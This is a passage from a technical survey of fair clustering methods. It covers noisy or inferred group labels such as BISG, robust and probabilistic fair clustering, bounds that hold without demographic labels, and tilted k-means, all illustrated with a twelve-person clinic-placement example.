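This complaint has no good answer if the repair is meant to reduce distances. Once the repair has produced its centres, the organisation can keep them and send everyone to the nearest one, which can't raise any group's cost. In the example, B keeps all of its gain, and A's average distance falls from 4.9 kilometres to 3.3. The reassignment only served to shift the means, so an organisation that can place the centres directly doesn't need it.

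Under proportional mixing, the organisation has a reason for each person's assignment, because the mixture depends on who belongs to each cluster. But for some people it would have to give their group as the reason, which invites the legal objection to unequal treatment. The burden of being moved may also fall more heavily on one group. Some methods switch people near the boundary because moving them increases the k-means objective only slightly, and *UniFair* points out that one group may be closer to the boundaries than another.

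A repaired clustering also has no rule for assigning newcomers, because it only lists which cluster each person in the data belongs to. If newcomers go to the nearest centre, the mix of groups in each cluster may drift back towards what it was before the repair. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Model-Based Clustering* that an organisation can find fair assignments for a whole batch of new people with the centres fixed, but not for people who arrive one by one.

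Their own solution replaces the list with a formula. They fit a probability model that gives each person's chance of belonging to each cluster from that person's features alone. During training, a penalty keeps the two groups' average chances close together for every cluster. A newcomer then goes to the most likely cluster without giving a group label. The fitting uses the labels, however, so this method trains a new clustering rather than repairing a finished one.

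## Working with guessed or error-prone labels

Fair-Lloyd and the repairs need correct group labels. Many organisations have labels with gaps and errors, or only guesses.

### Where imperfect labels come from

Some errors in group labels come from the people themselves. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* that survey respondents may hide their group because they fear discrimination. On a medical form, patients without a condition will often say so, while some who have it leave the question blank.

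Other labels are guesses. According to Imana and colleagues, LinkedIn infers users' ages from graduation dates and gender from first names, and Airbnb has people judge users' race from names and photos.

The standard US method for guessing race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula:

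P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Census tables supply both factors, and the analyst rescales the products so that they add to 1. Suppose 80% of a neighbourhood belongs to group A and 20% to group B, and a certain surname is four times as common in B as in A. The products are proportional to 0.8 × 1 for A and 0.2 × 4 for B, which are equal, so a resident with that surname has a 50% probability of belonging to each group.

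Multiplying the two factors is valid only if surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. That assumption fails if, for example, Indian and Vietnamese families, both counted as Asian, live in different neighbourhoods. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) addresses this by adding state voter file data on how surnames vary by area. Another problem is that the census tables include only surnames that occur at least 100 times, which leaves out many minority surnames, and the census often undercounts minority groups. *STRATA* (2025) gives BISG's error rate on Florida voter data as 15.1%.

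### How random errors shrink a measured gap

Suppose that a fraction a of the people labelled A really belong to A, and a fraction b of those labelled B really belong to B. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to cost, so that the mislabelled members of a group have the same average cost as its other members. An analyst who trusts the labels then obtains

measured cost(A) = a × cost(A) + (1 − a) × cost(B)

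measured cost(B) = b × cost(B) + (1 − b) × cost(A)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

In the twelve-person example, the true costs under plain k-means are 3 and 9. With a = b = 0.8, the measured costs are 4.2 and 7.8, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 3.6. If a + b = 1, the measured gap is zero regardless of the true gap. Lamy and colleagues prove the same identity for classification.

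The fractions a and b are calculated among the people who carry each label, so they can be low even when nearly all labels are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are in group B, the rest are in group A, and 10% of each group have the wrong label. The label B then covers 45 members of B and 95 members of A, so b is about 0.32. The measured gap is less than a third of the true gap.

The analyst can correct the gap by estimating a and b from a random sample of people whose true group is known, then dividing the measured gap by a + b − 1. The division also magnifies chance variation. Dividing by 0.6 raises the margin of error by two thirds, so the analyst needs almost three times as many people for the same precision.

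Random errors do less harm when the labels are used to place the centres. If the errors are unrelated to people's features, the measured gap is the same multiple of the true gap for every choice of centres, so it is zero exactly when the true gap is zero. In a large town with the same proportions as the twelve-person example and a = b = 0.8, Fair-Lloyd would still put the clinics at 1.5 and 23.9. But the errors limit how far the method can favour one group, because the weight on A's true cost can vary only between 1 − b and a. In the earlier example with a single centre, the best position is 0, but labels with a = b = 0.8 would leave the centre at 1.2.

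Not every fair method is this robust to label errors. *FairSplit* (2026) reports a classification experiment on celebrity photographs in which ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 points between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The fair method reduced the gap to 28.3 points with 10% of the group labels flipped at random, but with 30% flipped the gap was 53.1 points. With 30% of the labels deleted instead, it was 28.0 points. It may therefore be better to leave a doubtful label blank than to guess, at least if the blanks are spread randomly.

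### When the errors depend on cost

The correction can increase the error if the mislabelled people are unusual members of their group. Suppose that the two members of A at kilometre 20 are labelled B and everyone else is labelled correctly. Then a = 1 and b = 4/6. The measured costs are 1 for A and 9 for B, and dividing the gap of 8 by 2/3 gives 12, twice the true gap. If two members of A at kilometre 0 are mislabelled instead, a and b are the same, but the measured gap is 2.7 and the corrected gap is 4. The analyst can't tell from the error rates alone which of these has happened.

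Guesses based on addresses are especially prone to this problem, because where people live may also affect the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender. A rich neighbourhood has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group measures a gap of 100 points. Here a = b = 0.7, so the correction would give a gap of 250 points, which is impossible.

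The CFPB used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities. Chen and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to a single group. Each person then counts towards each group's average in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. In the lending example, this gives exactly 40 points.

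The weighted average is accurate if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same surname and area, but it can be badly wrong for clustering. Suppose the analyst knows only that the people at 0 and 4 live in a western district where a quarter of residents belong to B, and that those at 20 and 26 live in an eastern district where half do. The average cost is 3 in the west and 9 in the east, so the weighted averages are 4.5 for A and 6 for B. The estimated gap is 1.5 instead of 6 because the probabilities don't reflect that B's members in the west live further from the clinic than their neighbours.

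Other studies have also found errors in both directions. According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), standard methods of combining BISG with outcomes often underestimate disparities. It proposes a model, BIRDiE, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race and other recorded facts. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which errors in guessed race biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%. Imana and colleagues describe research on Uber users in which inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated disparities, but could still help identify their direction. Their own simulated audits of advertising missed real skew when the sample or the skew was small, but detected it after accounting for the inference errors.

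An analyst with true labels for a random sample can check whether the correction is safe by comparing the costs of the correctly and wrongly labelled members of each group. If these costs clearly differ, it is better to measure the gap within the sample.

### Probabilistic fair clustering

Two methods build imperfect labels into the clustering itself, and both aim at proportional mixing. The first is the probabilistic method of Esmaeili and colleagues, which limits each group's expected share of every cluster. With two groups, the algorithm has three steps:

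1. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm without labels and keep its centres.
2. Solve a linear programme that assigns people to these centres as cheaply as possible within the limits, allowing one person to be split between clusters.
3. Turn the fractions into whole assignments. In each cluster, sort people by their probability of belonging to B, divide the sorted list into slots that each add up to one person, and choose one whole person for each slot by solving a network-flow problem.

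People in the same slot have similar probabilities, so the last step changes the expected number of members of B in a cluster by at most one. If the first step is within a factor α of the best ordinary clustering, the final result is within a factor α + 2 of the best fair clustering. For k-means, this factor applies to the square root of the total cost, so even a perfect first step (α = 1) only guarantees a total cost within 9 times that of the best fair clustering.

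With more than two groups, the method randomly assigns each person a label according to their probabilities, then solves the ordinary mixing problem. This works if every cluster is large enough for chance differences to average out.

The team tested the two-group version on 4,521 bank customers grouped by marital status, with simulated labels that were 70% or 80% accurate. Ordinary k-means broke the limits by as many as 25 people in a cluster, while the team's method stayed within one person of them. The price of fairness was below 1.02. Assigning each person to the more probable group and then applying a standard mixing method gave a much higher clustering cost, and the resulting problem may have no solution. For example, if everyone has a 51% probability of belonging to A, this rule puts everyone in A.

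The price of fairness fell as the labels became less accurate. At 50% accuracy everyone has the same group probabilities, so any clustering meets the limits in expectation and the price of fairness is 1. A low price of fairness may therefore mean only that the analyst knows little about who belongs to which group.

### Robust clustering with uncertainty sets

A cluster can have the right expected mixture of groups and still be very lopsided in reality. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (Duppala, Luque and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 14 people who each have a 50% probability of being in either group. Every clustering is fair in expectation, but the members of a cluster could all turn out to belong to the same group. This is a realistic concern with BISG, because an outdated census figure affects everyone in a neighbourhood, and k-means on location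 will tend to put those neighbours in the same cluster.

Their method replaces the probabilities with two numbers for each group h. At most m⁺ people could belong to h but have another label, and at most m⁻ people could have the label h but belong to another group. Using two numbers allows for groups that people are more likely to hide or to claim falsely. The uncertainty set contains all labellings consistent with these numbers, and every cluster must meet the mixing limits under every one of these labellings.

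There may be exponentially many such labellings, but for each cluster it is enough to check the worst case, in which all the errors fall inside it:

(number labelled h + m⁺) / cluster size ≤ upper limit

(number labelled h − m⁻) / cluster size ≥ lower limit

In the twelve-person example, the plain k-means clusters appear to be 25% and 50% B. If one person labelled A might belong to B and one labelled B might belong to A, a cluster's share of B could be as low as 12.5% or as high as 75%.

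The algorithm minimises the longest distance from anyone to their centre, known as the k-center objective, rather than the k-means cost. For a trial distance R, it picks any remaining person as a centre, sets aside everyone within 2R of them, and repeats until nobody is left. It then uses a linear programme to search for an assignment that meets the worst-case limits with nobody further than 3R from their centre. The algorithm finds the smallest R that works with at most k centres, then rounds the fractional assignment so that each person belongs to one centre.

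The longest distance is at most three times the best possible, and the group shares break the limits by at most 2 divided by the sum of the m⁻ values. With two groups and 1,000 possible errors in each, this bound is 0.1 percentage points.

Duppala and colleagues compared this algorithm with probabilistic fair clustering and with a method that treats the labels as correct, using census and bank records and up to ten clusters. They allowed for label errors in 1% to 10% of the population in each group. The two older methods broke the limits by as much as 60 percentage points, while the robust method broke them by at most 0.1. The test was harsh on the older methods, since it used the worst possible labelling for one and flipped whole groups within a cluster together for the other, but it does show how much they depend on errors being benign.

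The robust method had a higher clustering cost, which rose with the number of errors allowed. This is partly because every cluster must contain more than m⁻ people with each label. If there are two groups and the errors could affect 10% of the population in each, every cluster needs more than 20% of the population, so there can be at most four clusters. An analyst who wants ten customer segments would need much better labels or have to accept a weaker guarantee.

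### What a version for group costs would need

Neither method limits how far a group's members are from their centres. One way to do so would be to minimise the largest expected group cost,

Σₓ p_g(x) × minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖² / Σₓ p_g(x),

where p_g(x) is the probability that person x belongs to group g. This needs no new theory, because the weighted objective in *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* lets groups overlap, and the probabilities can serve as the weights. Fair-Lloyd also works if each group's size, mean and scatter in a cluster use the same weights. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) applies the idea to supervised learning, multiplying each example's loss by its group probabilities.

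Guessed probabilities help only if they differ between people in the same cluster. With the eastern and western districts, everyone in a cluster has the same probability of belonging to B, so the two groups' weighted means in that cluster are equal. The centres stay at 1 and 23, and the true gap remains 6.

The other way would be to minimise the largest group cost under the worst allowed relabelling. For given centres, this worst-case cost is easy to calculate. B's cost is highest when the relabelling moves the people labelled A who are farthest from their centres into B, and the people labelled B who are closest to theirs out of it, up to the permitted numbers. For fixed clusters, the worst-case cost is a convex function of the centres, so standard software could replace Fair-Lloyd's line search.

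The table shows the effect in the twelve-person example if at most one label of each kind may be wrong.

| Centres | Largest group cost if the labels are right | Largest group cost under the worst relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means, 1 and 23 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Socially fair, 1.5 and 23.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Robust, about 2.1 and 23.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The robust centres gain less from correct labels but protect against a wrong label. Their total cost is about 72, compared with 65 for the socially fair centres.

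A simpler option is to draw, say, ten plausible labellings and treat each group in each labelling as a separate group in socially fair clustering. This protects only against the labellings drawn, but it works with existing software.

Supervised learning has worst-case methods for unreliable group labels. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) guarantees fairness for the true groups when the labels are noisy, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) deals with data in which only some people have labels. No one appears to have published an equivalent for group average costs in clustering in 2025 or 2026. *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (2026) protects against data that represent the population poorly, but not against wrong group labels, and *UniFair* takes the group labels as given.

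The worst-case version also depends less on the labels as it allows for more errors. If every label might be wrong, the worst case for a group of a given size is that it consists of the people furthest from their centres.

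## What can be promised when there are no labels

An organisation that never collected group labels has to use an attribute-blind method and allow for every possible labelling. Such a method can limit the average cost of every group above a certain size, but it can't guarantee equal costs across groups.

### Relabelling the twelve people

An attribute-blind method does not take the labels as input, so it returns the same clustering whatever the labels are. Suppose it puts the clinics at 1 and 23, as plain k-means does. Each of the six people at 0 then has a cost of 1, and each of the other six has a cost of 9. Group B has four members, who could be any of the 495 possible sets of four people out of twelve. The group costs depend only on how many of those four live at 0.

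| Members of B at 0 | Number of labellings | Average cost of A | Average cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 120 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 225 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 1 |

In the twelve-person example, B's members live at 4 and 26, so the actual labelling is one of the 15 that are worst for B. Under 225 other labellings there is no gap to correct, and under 135 the gap favours B. The method cannot distinguish these cases because the positions are the same in all of them.

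Whatever centres it uses, a clustering chosen without labels gives groups A and B equal average costs under every labelling only if everyone has the same cost. Suppose two people have different costs, u and a higher cost v, and a labelling puts the first in A and the second in B. Exchanging their labels leaves the clustering unchanged, but it raises A's average by (v − u)/n_A and lowers B's by (v − u)/n_B, where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. The difference between the averages changes, so it can't be zero under both labellings. Knowing the group sizes wouldn't help, because the exchange doesn't change them.

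*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalent result for supervised learning, where a model learns to predict known answers and its error on each example is called the loss. If the losses differ, some division into groups separates people with low losses from people with high losses.

Real labels aren't random, and someone may know that members of B tend to live at 4 and 26. But using that knowledge to place the clinics amounts to guessing the labels, so the method is no longer attribute-blind.

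Giving everyone the same cost is usually impossible, and it can be a bad idea even when it is possible. No placement of two clinics on the road gives all twelve people the same distance to travel. If the first clinic could be about 2.2 kilometres north of the road at kilometre 2, and the second were on the road at kilometre 23, everyone would travel 3 kilometres, and the groups would have equal costs under every labelling. But the eight people at kilometres 0 and 4 would travel only 2 kilometres if the first clinic were on the road, so moving it north makes them worse off and helps nobody.

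### Three limits on a group's cost

The minimum group share, r, is the smallest fraction of the population that a group can make up and still be protected. Group B is a third of the twelve people, so r = 1/3 covers it. For any fixed centres, three limits apply to the average cost of every group with at least this share, including groups nobody has identified. An analyst can calculate all three without labels, even for a clustering already in use.

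The simplest one uses only the overall average cost, μ. If a group has share s, then

μ = s × cost(group) + (1 − s) × cost(everyone else).

Costs are never negative, so μ is at least s × cost(group). The group's cost is therefore at most μ/s, which is at most μ/r. In the example, this average bound is 5/(1/3) = 15.

Plain k-means minimises the average bound, because it minimises μ. Its worst-group cost is also bounded relative to that of the socially fair clustering. Let Θ be the lowest worst-group cost that any centres achieve. The overall average is never above the worst group's average, so the lowest possible overall average is at most Θ. If every group has at least a share r of the points, the best k-means clustering therefore gives no group a cost above Θ/r. For r = 1/3 this bound is a factor of three, while the actual factor in the example is about 1.7, since B's cost is 9 instead of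 5.4.

A second limit also takes account of how much people's costs differ. Let V be the variance of the individual costs, which is the average squared difference between a person's cost and μ. If a group with share s has an average cost d above μ, everyone else's average must be ds/(1 − s) below μ. The variance between these two averages can't exceed the total variance, so

s d² + (1 − s) × (ds/(1 − s))² = d² s/(1 − s) ≤ V,

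and therefore

d ≤ √(V(1 − s)/s) ≤ √(V(1 − r)/r).

In the example, every cost is 4 away from the average of 5, so V = 16 and the variance bound is 5 + √32, or about 10.7. The bound is exact if everyone in the group has the same cost and everyone else shares another. B's actual cost is lower than the bound because two members of A also have a cost of 9.

The same calculation limits the group gap. With two groups, the gap is d/(1 − s), so it is at most √(V/(s(1 − s))). For B this bound is 8.5, and the true gap is 6. Wang, Li and colleagues also prove that the gap is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the losses, but they set no minimum group size. For twelve people their constant is about 97, so their bound is 390. They acknowledge that it is not very tight.

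The lowest of the three limits is the worst-share cost, the average cost of the worst-served fraction r of the population. In the example, that fraction is four people, and six people have a cost of 9, so the worst-share cost is 9. No group of four or more people can have a higher average, because the four highest costs have the highest average of any four, and adding more people can't raise it.

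No smaller limit holds for every group of that size, because the worst-served people might be the group that needs protection, and nobody can rule that out without labels. B's actual average cost is 9.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this quantity to test prediction models before deployment. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on an investment's worst days. For a prediction model, the analyst has to estimate the expected loss for each kind of person from noisy outcomes. K-means doesn't need this step because the features and the centres determine each person's cost exactly, so the analyst can sort the costs and average the highest ones.

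The worst-share cost can't exceed the average bound or the variance bound, because the worst-served people are themselves a group to which both apply. The average bound is sometimes lower than the variance bound. For example, if one of twelve people had a cost of 12 and the others had none, then for r = 1/3 the average bound would be 3 and the variance bound 5.7.

### Equally good blind solutions

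Choosing the centres that minimise the worst-share cost gives the strongest promise, but many clusterings can share the lowest value. In the twelve-person example, the worst-share cost for r = 1/3 has a minimum of 9, which it reaches whenever the second clinic is at 23 and the first is anywhere from 1 to 3.

| First clinic | Worst-share cost | Average cost of A | Average cost of B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
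| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.25 | 6.5 | 68 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 92 |

The four people near the second clinic determine the worst-share cost. The other eight don't affect it as long as none of them is more than 3 kilometres from a clinic. The first clinic can therefore be anywhere between 1 and 3 without changing the objective, even though its position determines which group has the lower cost. The two groups would have equal costs of 6.0 at about 2.25, but the objective is the same there as in the rest of that range.

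The variance bound is 10.7 at kilometre 1, 9 at kilometre 2 and 11.9 at kilometre 3, so minimising it selects kilometre 2, where the gap is only 1.25. This is lucky for B, because if its four members had lived near the second clinic instead, B's cost would be 9 at all three positions.

### Hashimoto's method and the chi-square ball

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea of protecting unknown groups by their size to prominence in supervised learning. It considers services such as speech recognition, where a model trained to minimise average loss makes more errors for people with minority accents. Some of those users give up, so the next version of the model trains on less of their speech and serves them even worse.

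The same thing could happen with cluster centres. If one of the two people at kilometre 4 stopped coming and the analyst recomputed the clustering, the first clinic would move from kilometre 1 to kilometre 0.57, and the cost of the person left at kilometre 4 would rise from 9 to 11.8.

Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that nobody knows the groups or how many there are, but that a lower limit on the size of the smallest one is known. Their method, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, gives each person a weight, with the weights averaging 1. It measures how far the weights are from equal by the average of (weight − 1)², called the chi-square divergence. All the weightings up to a chosen divergence form the chi-square ball, and the method chooses the model whose worst weighted average loss over that ball is lowest.

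The ball protects groups because each group corresponds to a weighting. If a group has share r, its members get weight 1/r and everyone else gets 0. The distance from equal weights is

r(1/r − 1)² + (1 − r) = (1 − r)/r.

A ball with radius (1 − r)/r therefore contains every group with a share of at least r. Within a ball of radius ρ, the weighted average can't exceed μ + √(ρV), and setting ρ = (1 − r)/r gives the variance bound. Hashimoto and colleagues used the radius ((1 − r)/r)², which is larger than necessary when r is below one half. For r = 1/3, their radius is 4 instead of 2.

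The exact worst case over the ball can be lower than the variance bound, because weights can't be negative. *Contextures* (2025) proves for prediction models that the exact worst case is never below the worst-share cost, and the same argument applies to costs. In all three rows of the table above, the exact worst case is 9, since no weighting can raise an average above the highest individual cost. So this objective can't distinguish the three positions either.

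Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. They paid people online to retype tweets from one of the two sets with the system's help, and collected 1,000 responses. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. The researchers used these answers to simulate the long-term effects on the number of users.

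Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. They find that the worst case is a well-served group that contains a badly served minority. Group A is a mild example. Its average cost is 3, but its two members at kilometre 20 have a cost of 9, and the method gives them the same priority as members of B.

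The method can also equalise losses by making everyone worse off. Wang, Li and colleagues tested it on law school records, training a model to predict a number between 0 and 1. Although they gave the method the true size of the smallest group, the model predicted about 0.5 for everyone. The difference between the groups' errors almost vanished, but the worst-off group's error rose from 0.20 under ordinary training to 0.25.

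### Blind Pareto fairness

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, looked for a classifier that minimises the loss of the worst possible group of at least a given size r. They proved that the lowest achievable worst-group loss is the same for any number of groups as for two, the people with high losses and everyone else, so the analyst only has to choose r.

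Their method also avoids unnecessary harm. If several classifiers are equally good for the worst group, it picks one that serves the remaining people as well as possible. In the twelve-person example, this rule would break the tie by placing the first clinic at 1, where the eight people outside the worst-served third have a total cost of 24, compared with 32 at 2 and 56 at 3. This is the plain k-means solution, so B's cost would stay at 9.

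Martinez and colleagues also bound how much worse a blind method can be than one with labels, and their argument carries over to clustering. In the example, minimising the worst-share cost guarantees every large enough group a cost of at most 9. A method with labels can't bring the worst group's cost below the lowest possible overall average, which is 5. Doing without labels therefore raises the worst group's cost by at most 4, and the actual difference here is at most 3.6.

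Their most important result for choosing r concerns small groups. Suppose a classifier predicts one of two outcomes, such as high or low income. From each set of people with identical features, take everyone with the rarer outcome and an equal number with the more common one. Within the resulting group, the features don't help predict the outcome, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss. The group's share of the population is twice the average probability of the rarer outcome. If r is at or below this share, tossing a coin for everyone best protects the worst possible group.

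On census income records, the critical size was about 30% of the population. Blind Pareto fairness was 51% to 54% accurate for each of four racial categories with r = 15%, and 79% to 88% accurate with r = 45%. Black people made up 9.6% of the records and Asian and Pacific Islander people 2.9%, so any r small enough to cover these groups would have made the classifier almost useless to them.

K-means doesn't collapse in this way, because a person's cost depends only on the features and the centres. A small r causes other problems.

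### Choosing the minimum group share

To choose r, an analyst needs the size of the smallest group to be protected but not anyone's label. Census figures or a survey may be enough if they describe the people in the data. If a group makes up a tenth of a town but only a twentieth of the clinic patients being clustered, r should be at most 1/20.

Protecting groups defined by a combination of attributes requires a smaller share. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or older, they set the share to 5%, that of the smallest such group.

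The table shows how the three limits change with r in the plain k-means clustering.

| Minimum group share | Average bound | Variance bound | Worst-share cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 15 | 10.7 | 9 |
| 1/6 | 30 | 13.9 | 9 |
| 1/12 | 60 | 18.3 | 9 |

As r shrinks, the worst-share cost rises no higher than the highest individual cost, 9 here. The other two limits soon rise far above any cost a real group could have.

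The problem of minimising the worst-share cost also changes with r. When r = 1, it is plain k-means. When r covers a single person, it is the k-center problem, in which only the longest distance matters. In *Interpolating between k-Median and k-Center*, Chakrabarty and Swamy (2017) studied the range between these extremes for unsquared distances, minimising the sum of a chosen number of the largest ones.

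A smaller r can be worse for the group it is meant to protect. In the example, r = 1/2 puts the first clinic at 2, where B's cost is 6.5. With r = 1/3, B's true share, any position from 1 to 3 is equally good, and B's cost may be as high as 9.

A small r also makes the result sensitive to errors in the data. If one record among 1,000 contains a typing error and has a squared distance of 10,000, it adds 10 to the overall average but 200 to the average of the worst 5%. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) criticises both Hashimoto's method and blind Pareto fairness for giving too much weight to outliers, and notes that such methods sometimes do worse than ordinary training. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist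 mainly of misclassified cases rather than members of a disadvantaged community.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes a remedy called DORO, which calculates the worst-case loss after leaving out the small fraction of the data whose removal lowers it most. In clustering, these would be some of the records furthest from their centres, and without labels nobody can tell whether they are typing errors or belong to people in the group that needs protection. Checking the most distant records by hand is safer when there are few enough of them.

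An analyst who can't justify a particular r can instead set the highest acceptable average cost. Li and colleagues then look for the smallest share at which the worst-share cost stays within that limit. If the limit is 8 in the twelve-person example, plain k-means is guaranteed to meet it only for groups that make up at least 57% of the population. Moving the first clinic from 1 to 2 lowers this share to 42%. B is too small for either guarantee to cover it, although its actual cost in the second clustering is 6.5, which is within the limit.

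## Giving distant points more weight

Some attribute-blind methods change the k-means objective to give more weight to people far from their centre. The analyst doesn't have to choose a minimum group share. In the twelve-person example, the extra weight helps the two members of B at kilometre 4, who live further from the first clinic than anyone else in their cluster. But it helps them because of where they live, and in other data the distant people may mostly belong to the group that is already better off.

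### Tilted k-means

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Highly-Efficient Large-Scale k-means with Individual Fairness*, designed tilted k-means so that people in the same cluster would be at roughly equal distances from its centre. In one of their examples, two people use the same mobile phone mast, but the one at the edge of its range gets a much weaker signal. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues call equal treatment within a cluster individual fairness and leave fairness between groups to other work.

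In plain k-means, each cluster contributes the sum of its members' costs to the objective. In tilted k-means, it contributes

(1/t) × log[(1/n) × Σ exp(t × cost)],

where the sum runs over all n people and anyone outside the cluster counts as having a cost of zero. The analyst chooses t, which must be positive. When t is close to 0, this is almost exactly the sum of the members' costs divided by n, so the method is plain k-means. As t grows, the largest cost dominates the sum, and the contribution approaches the cost of the cluster's furthest member.

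For a given cluster, the best centre is a weighted mean of the members, in which each person has the weight exp(t × cost):

c = Σ exp(t‖x − c‖²) x / Σ exp(t‖x − c‖²).

The weights depend on c, so the formula has to be applied repeatedly. In the left-hand cluster of the twelve-person example, with t = 0.1 and the clinic starting at 1, the people at 0 have a weight of 1.1 and those at 4 a weight of 2.5, which gives a weighted mean of 1.70. Recalculating the weights with the clinic at 1.70 gives a mean of 1.19, and after more rounds the clinic settles at 1.40. With t = 0.5, the clinic keeps jumping between the two ends of the cluster.

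The algorithm therefore moves the centres in small steps:

1. Choose starting centres with k-means++.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Draw a random batch of people, and move each centre a short way towards its members in the batch, with the distant ones pulling harder. Repeat this a few times.
4. Return to step 2 until the centres barely move or the algorithm reaches a maximum number of rounds.

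To calculate the weights exactly, the algorithm needs the tilted cost of each cluster over the whole population. A faster version keeps a running estimate E for each cluster and updates it from each batch:

new E = (1/t) × log[(1 − b) × exp(t × old E) + b × exp(t × E in the batch)],

where b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest batch counts. Each person's weight is then exp(t × cost − t × E). Subtracting E also helps with a numerical problem, since ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent exp(x) once x passes about 709.

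Assigning everyone to the nearest centre doesn't always minimise the tilted objective, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it does. When t is very large, the objective is the sum of each cluster's highest cost. Suppose someone has a cost of 10 in a cluster whose highest cost is 100, and would have a cost of 9 in a neighbouring cluster whose highest cost is 1. Moving them to the nearer centre raises the sum from 101 to 109. The nearest-centre rule is still the right one for the people concerned, but the objective may not fall in every round.

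### What tilting does to the twelve people

The table shows the tilted solution for several values of t, with distances in kilometres, and the socially fair solution from Fair-Lloyd.

| Method | Clinics | Average cost of A | Average cost of B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | 1 and 23 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| Tilted, t = 0.1 | 1.40 and 23 | 3.72 | 7.88 | 5.11 |
| Tilted, t = 0.5 | 1.78 and 23 | 4.63 | 6.96 | 5.41 |
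| Tilted, very large t | 2 and 23 | 5.25 | 6.50 | 5.67 |
| Fair-Lloyd, with labels | 1.5 and 23.9 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 5.41 |

At t = 0.5, tilted k-means has the same overall average cost as Fair-Lloyd, but B's average is 2.3 higher than A's. A very large t narrows the gap to 1.25 and raises the overall average to 5.67. Tilting can't narrow the gap further because it never moves the second clinic. The four people assigned to that clinic all live 3 kilometres from it, two on each side, so they get equal weight and the clinic stays where it is. Fair-Lloyd moves it towards the members of B at 26, which requires knowing who belongs to B.

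In the second town from the discussion of unequal treatment, where the two people at 4 belong to A, plain k-means gives both groups an average cost of 5. Tilting with a very large t still moves the first clinic to 2, which raises A's average to 5.25 and B's to 6.5. Both groups are worse off on average, and their average costs are no longer equal.

### Does the variance always fall?

Zhu and colleagues measure fairness by the variance of the members' costs within each cluster. Under plain k-means, six people in the left-hand cluster have a cost of 1 and two have a cost of 9, so the variance is 12. With the clinic at 2, everyone in that cluster has a cost of 4 and the variance is zero. The variance over the whole population also falls, but not to zero, because people in the right-hand cluster still have a cost of 9.

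The paper's main theorem states that, for a fixed cluster whose centre solves the weighted-mean equation exactly, the variance falls as t rises. The proof assumes that every record has been rescaled to length 1. This is a strong assumption, because all the records then lie on a sphere whose middle is equally far from each of them. A position with zero variance therefore always exists, which is rarely true of ordinary data.

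Without that rescaling, the variance can rise. Suppose eleven people share one clinic, with one living at kilometre 0, eight at kilometre 9 and two at kilometre 19. Plain k-means puts the clinic at 10, where the costs are 100, 1 and 81. A very large t puts it at 9.5, halfway between the two ends, where the costs are about 90, 0.25 and 90. The variance rises from about 1,500 to 1,607. However, in experiments on five sets of location data, Zhu and colleagues found that the variance fell as t rose from 0.01 to 0.5, so such cases may be uncommon at moderate values of t.

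### What the experiments compare

The team compared tilted k-means with plain k-means++ and five fair clustering methods on twelve data sets. The fair methods have a different aim, "service in your neighbourhood", which entitles each person to a centre within roughly the distance that contains their n/k nearest people. In the twelve-person example, n/k is 6. The people at 0 are entitled to a clinic where they live, since six people live there, while the people at 26 are entitled only to one within 22 kilometres. Zhu and colleagues criticise this standard because it permits large differences between people who share a centre.

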